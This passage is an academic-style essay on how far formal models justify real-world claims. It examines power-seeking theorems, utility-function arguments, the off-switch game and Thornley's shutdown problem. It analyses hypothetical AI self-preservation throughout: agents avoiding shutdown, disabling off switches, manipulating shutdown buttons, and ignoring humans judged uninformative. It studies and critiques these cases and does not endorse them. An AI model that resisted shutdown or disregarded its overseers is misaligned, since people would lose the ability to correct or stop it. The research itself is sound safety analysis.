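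Pindyck is even more critical of the formulas that estimate economic damage from warming, because modellers have neither theory nor adequate data to base them on. They usually choose numbers that give a loss of 1 or 2 per cent of output at 2°C and up to about 4 per cent at 4°C, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus supported his choice with a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had taken it from a survey of such models.

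Two simple formulas meet this standard. If $T$ is the warming in degrees Celsius, the percentage loss could be $T^2/4$ or $2^T/4$. Both give 1 per cent at 2°C and 4 per cent at 4°C, and they nearly agree at 3°C. At 7°C the first gives a loss of about 12 per cent and the second 32 per cent. Formulas that agree about mild warming can therefore differ widely about a catastrophe, which Pindyck considers the most important case for policy. Yet the models' output can look very exact. A US government working group ran three of these models, chose a middling discount rate of 3 per cent without claiming that it was correct, and settled on $21 a ton, which it later raised to $33.

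Modellers can respond by including the uncertainty in the model. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, recent work has done this, and it can change the recommended policy significantly. This improves on a single made-up number, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities. Pindyck points out that the bell curve used for the strength of feedbacks in one climate model was simply an assumption.

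He regards cutting emissions as insurance against a catastrophe, and doesn't conclude that governments should wait for better models. He would rather have economists make rough, openly subjective estimates of the catastrophe's probability and cost, as analysts once did for nuclear war.

### What formal arguments are good for

Schwartz used mathematics to find the hidden premise behind Birkhoff's theorem, and Romer wants economists to write clearer mathematics, not less of it. Verbal arguments have hidden premises too. Romer criticises Lucas for asserting that knowledge embodied in books, machines and other capital cannot by itself sustain growth. Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* explains that this is true only in models where the return on such capital eventually falls to zero. Lucas's claim sounds general, but writing out the model exposes the condition. Bruegel's *Mathiness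 in economics* recalls that Paul Samuelson, who did much to make economics mathematical, thought putting such inherently mathematical ideas into prose took "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type".

Formal arguments also help people find errors in what they already believe. Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who says that mathematicians use logic mainly to derive true conclusions from true premises, while empirical scientists use it almost exclusively to infer from a false conclusion that at least one premise is false. Geologists could reason this way from Kelvin's age for the Earth.

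Biologists value *proof-of-concept models*, which check whether a verbal argument can work. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's long tail attracts peahens because it is a handicap that only a high-quality bird can bear. Several theorists tried to model the idea and concluded that it would not work. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which it did. Grafen had shown that the idea was coherent, and so worth looking for evidence of in real birds, but not that peacocks' tails evolved for this reason.

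### What could happen and what will

One working example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. A claim that it will happen is much stronger, because that claim has to hold in every situation that fits what people know about the target.

Akerlof's model can support two opposite "could" claims, that ignorance could destroy a market and that a market could survive the same ignorance. If the cars' values start from zero again, and each car is worth $r$ times as much to a buyer as to its owner, then the average car on sale at a price $p$ is worth $rp/2$ to a buyer. With Akerlof's value of 1.5 for $r$, this is less than the price and nobody buys, but if $r$ is 2.5, it is more than the price and every car can sell. To say what will happen in a particular market, somebody has to measure $r$.

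Even a claim that something could happen requires some evidence about the world. A model shows that an outcome is really possible only if its assumptions could all hold together in the real system it represents. For example, a model of frictionless ice does not show that a skater could glide forever, because real ice has friction.

Suppose an AI system disables its own off switch in a model with realistic assumptions. The model is a counterexample to the claim that this cannot happen, and that may be enough to justify an easy precaution, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. It doesn't support a forecast that AI systems will usually behave this way. Likewise, a model in which the system always allows people to switch it off shows that safe behaviour is possible, but doesn't justify removing the precaution.

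### A test for each charge

A reader can apply the following tests to any paper that draws conclusions about the world from a formal model. Failing a test weakens the paper's argument but does not refute its conclusion.

| Charge | Test | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The author takes a simplification literally | Change one assumption slightly and redo the derivation. Then write out the premise that connects the theorem to the world. | The conclusion disappears, or it follows from the connecting premise without the theorem. |
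| Certainty inside the model narrows where the result applies | Set aside the assumptions that only remove disturbances, and look for a real case that meets all the others. | No such case exists, or it is not the one that the author discusses. |
| The words claim more than the symbols | Replace each everyday word in the conclusion with its mathematical definition. | The conclusion becomes much weaker, or a word turns out to have no definition. |
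| The author offers advice but defends only a thought experiment | Compare the recommendations with the author's reply to criticism of the assumptions. | The reply would be just as good if the model had no bearing on policy. |
| An exact answer conceals arbitrary inputs | Recalculate with numbers and formulas that other experts would defend. | The answers differ enough to reverse the recommendation. |

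## Do the power-seeking theorems show that capable agents will seek power?

People who fear that AI will take power from humanity rarely assume that someone will tell it to. They appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would pursue some of the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this informally. For example, money and electricity are useful both for curing cancer and for breeding racehorses, and a machine that has been switched off can do neither. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell replied that such fears project human drives onto machines. Turner and colleagues tried to make progress by working out what optimal agents do in a model that contains no human drives.

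### A robot in a doorway

The theorems use a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions but no reward function. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about the future, so a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now.

Suppose a robot is standing in a doorway. It can shut itself down permanently or step into an office. From the office it can go on to a workshop. It can stay in either room forever, but it can never return to the doorway.

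Given a policy, one can add up the robot's visits to each state, counting later visits for less. The result is a *visit distribution*:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the agent's state at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot that shuts down at once has discounted visit counts of 1 for the doorway and 9 for the shutdown state. A robot that goes through the office to the workshop and stays there has counts of 1 for the doorway, 0.9 for the office and 8.1 for the workshop. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of the policy.

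The set of all visit distributions available from a state covers everything the agent could do from there. This set doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so Turner and colleagues can use it to reason about many goals at once.

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

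$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent cannot change, and the fraction in front keeps the result bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutting down, the robot receives the same reward forever. A single random number averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. In the office, the robot can choose between the office's reward and the workshop's. The better of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the office has a power of 2/3. Stepping into the office therefore counts as "seeking power" in the theorems' sense, even though the model contains no one for the robot to have power over.

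These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If every function in the range rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have a power of 1 and the office a power of 0.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues compare permutations so that they don't have to choose a range. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. For the robot, let the three numbers be 10, 5 and 0, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The doorway's reward makes no difference, because the robot leaves the doorway whatever it does.

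| Shutdown | Office | Workshop | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Enter the office |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Enter the office |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Enter the office |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Enter the office |

In four of the six permutations, the robot does best by staying on, because two of the three possible locations of the highest reward are beyond the doorway.

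"Most" has a precise and fairly weak meaning here. One action beats another for most reward functions if, for any starting set of reward values, at least as many permutations of those values favour the first action as favour the second. Permutations that favour neither action are not counted, and an even split is enough. For example, if $\gamma$ falls below 0.5, the robot in the fourth row discounts later reward too heavily to walk to the workshop, and shuts down instead. The count is then three against three, which still satisfies the definition.

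Two of the paper's results have become known as its power-seeking theorems. In simplified form, they are:

1. *More options mean more power.* Suppose that the visit distributions available from state $s$ contain a copy of those available from state $s'$. Then at every discount rate, $s$ has at least as much power as $s'$ for most reward functions.
2. *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Suppose that the visit distributions available after action $a$ contain a copy of those available after action $a'$, and that the agent can reach the states beyond these actions only by taking one of them. Then at every discount rate, $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$ for most reward functions.

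One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. If "shutdown" and "office" swap labels, "shut down for ever" becomes "stay in the office for ever", which the robot can do. From the office, the robot can also go to the workshop.

The proof relies on the fact that whenever a reward function makes shutdown the better choice, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the office produces one that makes the office the better choice. Each permutation that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours the office, so at least as many permutations favour the office as favour shutdown.

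Another result covers optimal agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent tends not to settle in any one state if it could settle in several others. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by the nearest ghost leads to one "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes open. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

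### Where the theorems do not apply

The copy has to be exact, and chance events easily prevent this. Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good on its way into the office. Every plan that involves the office now carries that risk, and swapping labels cannot turn a certain shutdown into a 99 per cent chance of one outcome and a 1 per cent chance of another. The second theorem no longer applies, even though the robot's situation has barely changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness causes this problem and hope that somebody will extend the results to sets that are "almost similar".

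Loops cause a different problem. Suppose the robot cannot stay in either room and must patrol between them, so that its long-run reward is the average of the two. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, a patient robot shuts down in two permutations, patrols in two, and is indifferent in the other two, where shutdown and patrolling both give a reward of 5. The robot no longer tends to avoid shutdown, although patrolling still takes it to twice as many places. In the theorems, that tendency depends on how many separate futures the agent can choose between, rather than how many places it visits.

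The long-run result also concerns where an agent ends up, and it doesn't show which action the agent takes first. Turner and colleagues draw conclusions about actions by considering choices whose options lead to separate sets of outcomes. They think such choices are common wherever actions are irreversible. If the robot could walk back from the office and shut down, the sets of outcomes would overlap and this argument would not apply.

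Finally, an optimal agent will sometimes pass up a more powerful state. Turner discovered this when Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem in how he had interpreted an earlier theorem. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of a student who can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school gives her more power because she can still go to college afterwards, so all three careers remain open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one for her, she should go straight to college two times out of three. Turner accepted that no theorem could show that agents simply head for the most powerful states, and that his result "wasn't as suggestive as I thought". The 2021 paper includes an example with the same structure, in which one state has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3. Going to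 the more powerful state first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### From the theorem to a forecast

Somebody who wants to use the theorems to predict that a future AI system will resist shutdown needs at least four premises:

1. The system chooses its actions as an optimal policy would.
2. It faces a finite environment whose current state it can fully observe and whose workings it knows.
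3. Shutdown is a single state without an exit, and staying on leaves several separate futures open.
4. The share of permutations that favour an action is a good guide to how likely the system is to have a goal that favours it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They point out that real tasks are usually only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. On the fourth premise, they concede that some permutations may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

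The fourth premise matters most, because a robot has only one reward function. If its rewards are 10 for shutdown, 5 for the office and 0 for the workshop, its optimal policy is to shut down, even though four of the six permutations of those rewards would keep it running. We can use that count to forecast what the robot will do only if we also assume something about how it came to have its rewards and which others it might easily have had.

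### Agents that are not optimal

Later work weakens the first two premises. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called *retargetability*. The property applies to procedures that take a setting as input and choose an outcome. The setting could be a utility function, or simply a number from 1 to 6. Suppose every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in $n$ different ways that lead to something else, and no two of the rearranged settings are ever the same. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to something else as lead to shutdown.

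This answers a question the 2021 paper left open, whether having more alternatives to shutdown guarantees a stronger tendency to avoid it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. A program that picks the move with the highest immediate reward can be retargeted from "down" to any of the other four, so at least four times as many settings lead it to favour one of those four as lead it to favour "down".

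The theorem applies widely because it requires little of the decision-maker. Turner and Tadepalli count even a program that picks one of Pac-Man's three possible fates at random as retargetable. This program has no goal, and it survives two times in three only because death is one of the three fates. The theorem does not cover a program that always makes the same choice, because such a program is not retargetable.

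Turner and Tadepalli speculate that AI systems will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people can direct a useful system towards many different tasks. That seems right, but people don't choose a system's settings at random. A programmer could retarget a chess program to lose by swapping the rewards for victory and defeat. In each pair of settings related by this swap, one would make the program play to lose, and almost nobody has a reason to choose it.

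In a footnote, they also report Turner's earlier doubt about treating rewards as goals. Rewards determine how an algorithm adjusts a neural network during training, but they do not ensure that the finished network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a child who gets sweets for practising the piano may grow up loving music, or sweets, or neither. Turner now goes further and considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety.

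*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes training into account. Krakovna and Kramar define a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random. They prove that if the agent faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation, it is likely to avoid shutting down.

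Suppose training has fixed the robot's rewards for the office and the workshop, but the robot has never encountered shutdown or either of two rooms upstairs. Training then places no constraint on its rewards for those three outcomes. If the robot has to choose between shutting down and going upstairs, where it can stay in either room, going upstairs is again the better choice in four of the six possible orderings of those rewards. But this result depends on what the training left out. If the engineers had also rewarded the robot for shutting down on request, goals that conflict with doing so would no longer be in the set consistent with its training.

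There is also some evidence that trained agents don't learn goals at random from those compatible with their training. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When placed where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Countless goals were compatible with its training, including absurd ones, but it learned one closely connected with what had earned it rewards. Krakovna and Kramar could accept this, because they are trying to predict only whether an agent will avoid shutdown, and an agent that collects keys also has to stay on. But they would then be relying on a claim about which goals training tends to produce, rather than on the assumption that goals are drawn at random.

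Defenders may do better with a claim of that sort. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines methods that learn a reward function from human judgements. People tend to approve of situations that they expect to lead to something good, and the learned reward function can then score those situations as good in themselves. For example, people might rate a robot highly for having a full battery, and the robot might come to value charging for its own sake. The paper constructs a simple case in which even a slight confusion of this kind has severe effects. If training often goes wrong in this way, it will produce systems that overvalue things that are useful for many purposes, such as money and influence. Power-seeking could then be more common than a count of permutations suggests.

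### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems support a different premise from the one the argument for catastrophe needs. He divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those means. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: that many agents would pursue such means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. For example, more money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

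The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In Thorstad's view, shutdown avoidance explains why people could not simply switch off a machine that was already trying to take over, but not why the machine would try. An agent with much power in the technical sense is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But they offer no proof, and they admit that they do not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking agents disempower others.

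*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) relates this to a result from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence*. Gallow asked which means agents would tend to favour if one assumed very little about their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only three: keeping options open, preserving their current goals, and leaving less to chance. The first fits well with the power-seeking theorems. But Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving an AI system with fewer agents to interact with.

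Defenders could reply that the gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering everybody is narrower than the bank robbery example suggests. If people cannot switch a machine off, they cannot stop its other mistakes either, so a machine that resists shutdown has already taken some control away from them. This makes shutdown avoidance a serious problem in its own right, though the gap is still large.

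Thorstad's second objection uses the same counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the second theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

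A small Dreamland is enough to make the doorway robot favour shutdown in most permutations. If it has three sleep modes in place of one shutdown state, there are five places where it could settle, and a patient robot goes to sleep in 72 of the 120 permutations. A modeller could also make shutdown rarer by keeping one shutdown state and the office but dividing the workshop into a hundred workbenches where the robot could settle. Shutdown is then best in only 1 permutation out of 102. These two versions and the original could all describe the same robot in the same building.

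Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would choose Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and it doesn't support the argument about shutdown either.

Turner and colleagues could accept the second half of the dilemma and explain why the outside world is different. Developers mostly want AI systems to affect things like code, medicines and sales. Many differences between states of the world matter for such a goal, but differences between flocks of imaginary sheep don't. This reply is plausible and justifies counting more options outside Dreamland than inside it. But it rests on a claim about what AI systems' goals are about, and the theorem neither contains nor supports that claim.

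Thorstad's last objection is that permutations of an agent's values tell us little about how that agent behaves. He imagines meeting an old lady at a kerb, where he values helping her across at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the great majority of permutations would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He thinks that a superintelligent machine would likewise need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

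This is a good reason not to treat the count as a probability, and the counted options in Dreamland are another. His comparison with himself is less convincing, because it assumes that training shapes a machine's values about as reliably as genes and upbringing shape a person's, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. The 2024 paper raises a related complaint, that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. Thorstad has evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. He acknowledges that someone could argue that a machine might understand moral reasons without being moved by them, but he thinks nobody has made that argument yet.

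### What survives Soundness Analysis

Panjwani and Lehtinen tried Soundness Analysis on a model of corruption, so the following application to power-seeking is not theirs. The method is to look for premises that hold in the model and are also true of the world, and then to see how much of the conclusion follows from those premises alone. Three candidates are:

1. A machine cannot act after it has shut down for good.
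2. Some goals are less likely to succeed if the machine that pursues them stops acting.
3. If a machine pursues a goal and recognises that one option makes success less likely than another, it takes the other option, unless something else that it pursues outweighs the difference.

It follows that a machine with such a goal will avoid shutdown if it recognises that shutdown would reduce its chances of achieving the goal, unless something else outweighs this. The robot behaves this way whenever its highest reward is in the workshop and it is patient enough to go there. The argument doesn't require optimal behaviour, a finite environment or a single shutdown state, and Dreamland doesn't affect it. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true only of machines that pursue goals in roughly this sense, and whether a machine does so is a separate question.

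The theorems do not show that most capable agents will seek power. That conclusion would require a true premise about which goals machines will have, and the permutations do not provide one. One possible premise is that people mostly build AI systems for tasks that fail if the system stops halfway. This is vaguer, but people can check it by looking at what developers sell. The theorems also do not support any conclusion about power over humans, because the model contains no humans.

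The remaining claim is close to the informal argument that Omohundro and Bostrom had already made. The theorems add a reply to the objection that this argument is anthropomorphic. The robot in the doorway has no fear of death or instinct for survival, but under many reward functions it still does best to stay on. A machine can therefore avoid shutdown without human-like drives. The patrol and college examples also show that the informal thesis fails in some cases, which is hard to notice without a model.

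If developers can reliably make a machine's aim to stop on request strong enough to outweigh the advantage of staying on, the machine will shut down when asked. All three premises can still be true of it, because the third allows for this exception.

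## How much rests on assuming that an AI has a utility function?

The agents in the power-seeking theorems assign a number to every state and act to maximise the total. Nobody programs such numbers into a modern language model. A well-known argument holds that this doesn't matter, because any sufficiently capable machine will behave as if it had a utility function. Stephen Omohundro made an early version in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, developed it further. The argument combines a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s with the claim that a machine whose preferences violated the theorem's assumptions would be easy to exploit.

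### The axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $A \succ B$ if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, and $A \succsim B$ if it either prefers $A$ or is indifferent. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The four axioms are:

1. *Completeness.* For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The agent can compare everything.
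2. *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
3. *Continuity.* If $A \succ B \succ C$, then some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is better than $B$, and some other gamble between them is worse than $B$.
4. *Independence.* If $A \succ B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$ for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that

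$$A \succ B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] > \mathbb{E}_B[u]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A[u]$ is the expected utility of lottery $A$. The agent need not calculate anything. The theorem says only that an observer could predict its choices from $u$.

### Three hundred dollars for the same van

Suppose a company's purchasing system prefers van A to van B, van B to van C, and van C to van A, which violates transitivity. The system owns van A and will pay $100 to swap its van for one it prefers. A dealer offers van C for van A plus $100, then van B for van C plus $100, and finally van A for van B plus $100. The system accepts each offer. It now owns the van it started with, the company is $300 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

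Money pumps also exist against agents that violate completeness or independence, although these rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses. Nobody has devised one for continuity. The nearest equivalent involves someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ but won't accept any risk of $C$, however small, to get $A$ instead of $B$. She would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million chance of $C$, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. Each penny lowers her risk of $C$, so she isn't certain to lose, although paying may look foolish.

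### Would a capable machine avoid money pumps?

In a summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris breaks the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Harris is summarising the work of the philosopher Adam Bales, who rejects all three claims.

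The argument for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that developers put enormous effort into making their systems competent and discard the ones that perform badly. But a weakness does no harm until someone exploits it. The purchasing system loses money only if a dealer finds the right three vans and offers them in the right order. The company could also protect itself by limiting the system to one swap a year, without making its preferences any more consistent.

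Defenders can reply that a money pump doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent. A scheduling system with cyclical preferences might keep moving the same workers between the same shifts, wasting resources each time, and its developers would notice. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to be roughly consistent in the choices they make often, but a weaker reason to expect consistency in situations no system has faced before, where most AI catastrophe scenarios take place.

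The philosopher Elliott Thornley has pointed out a more precise problem with the claim that only expected-utility maximisers avoid exploitation. Suppose a machine has no preference between vans A and B, and a $100 scratch on van A would not change that. Its preferences are incomplete, because if it were indifferent in the ordinary sense, the scratch would make it prefer B. A dealer could swap its van A for van B, and then swap van B for a scratched van A, leaving the machine with something it considers worse than what it started with. Thornley's solution is for the machine never to take an option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the unscratched van A, it would then refuse the scratched one, and so avoid the loss without ranking A against B.

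A machine with incomplete preferences may still miss opportunities. Suppose it judges plans by speed and by safety, and refuses any change that makes either worse. Tomorrow it will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One adds 3 points of speed and removes 1 point of safety, while the other does the reverse. If it refuses whichever offer comes, it gains nothing, but if it decides today to accept, it gains an average of 1 point on each measure. A machine that plans ahead will therefore start trading speed against safety, as it would if it had a single utility function. This argument has some merit, but many exchange rates between speed and safety would fit the same plan, and the argument doesn't determine which one the machine will use. It also doesn't imply that the machine has a preference between a fast plan and a safe plan when it has to choose only once.

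### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a simpler objection to the idea that the axioms let people make any predictions. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 to every other history. Such a function can be constructed for any behaviour, including that of the purchasing system, which maximises a function that ranks highest the history in which it pays $300 to get its own van back. The money pump counts against the system only if we assume that its preferences concern vans and money and not the trades themselves. Saying that an AI will maximise some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

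Defenders reply that nobody expects such functions in practice. A machine that produces working code despite many different obstacles is much easier to describe by that result than by a list of its movements. This is plausible, but the prediction then depends on a claim about which goals machines will have, as it does with the power-seeking theorems. The axioms add only that the machines will pursue those goals consistently.

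### The off-switch game

Assuming that an AI has a utility function can also give grounds for reassurance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has an action in mind and three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but isn't sure what that is.

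Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges perfectly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

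The robot does best by deferring, because the human will stop it in exactly the cases where it ought to stop. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4, so a human can be wrong 30 per cent of the time, but not half the time, and still get to use the off switch.

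The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good defers only if $e$ is below 0.01. The threshold can be much higher when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, acting at once is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth $9.9 - 14.9e$, so the robot defers if $e$ is below about 0.34.

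Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. If the human always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks that the action could be either good or bad. They also derive a formula for the robot's incentive to defer, $\Delta$, when its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

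$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how much more likely the human is to let the robot proceed as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human is responsive, and less reason when the human often overrules it.

The bell curve is mainly a convenience. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows arbitrary beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The reassuring result depends much more on other premises than on the bell curve.

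### Why the robot defers

The most important assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot's goal is to achieve whatever the human wants. A robot with its own fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, would learn nothing relevant to that goal from the human's decision, and it would still have a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. People who worry about misaligned AI fear that developers will fail to build a robot with the right goal, and the off-switch game doesn't address that.

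The robot also has to be uncertain about the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, asking the human can only do harm, since the human might say no by mistake. But making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it safe but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

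The human's decision must also be informative. If lightning operated the switch, being switched off would reveal nothing about the action, so the robot would never do better by leaving the switch working. For example, a toddler alone in a self-driving car is an uninformative human, and should not have a big red off switch. A very capable AI might come to regard adults similarly, and according to the model it would be right to ignore them if its opinion of them was correct.

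Finally, the model assumes that asking the human carries no penalty and is the robot's only way to learn about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that once communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. In the example above, a perfect judge's advice is worth 4 points, so the robot would go without it if the penalty for asking were 5.

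Benavoli and colleagues also tried the game with robots that learn what a human wants from examples of her choices. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 error-prone choices to learn from, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers conclude that developers should not build assistants that make only point estimates of human preferences.

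All this assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. That theorem depends on the independence axiom, and an agent that violates the axiom may prefer not to have free information. Anyone who dismisses the power-seeking theorems because they doubt that future machines will have utility functions should be equally doubtful of this reassuring result.

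### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In the off-switch game, the robot has the human's goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, drops that assumption. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest such an agent is difficult to design.

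His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose the agent values staying on at 8 and shutting down at 3, and the probability of a press is 0.5 if it does nothing, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. The expected value is then 5.5 for doing nothing, 7.5 for trying to prevent the press, and 3.5 for trying to cause it. If the two values were swapped, trying to cause the press would be the agent's best option.

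The numbers make the example easier, but the theorem doesn't need them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It likes a higher chance of something better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between options that it is indifferent between.
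- It plans by working backwards from its own predicted later choices.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Thornley's theorem does not require an agent's preferences to be complete or continuous. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem without having a utility function, so refuting the money-pump argument would not refute the theorem.

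An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about whether anyone presses the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Completeness helps to explain why. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between writing 10 reports before shutting down and writing 12 because it stayed on, it must be exactly indifferent. Adding one report to either side then creates a preference, unless the agent doesn't care about reports, which would make it of little use for writing them. *The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

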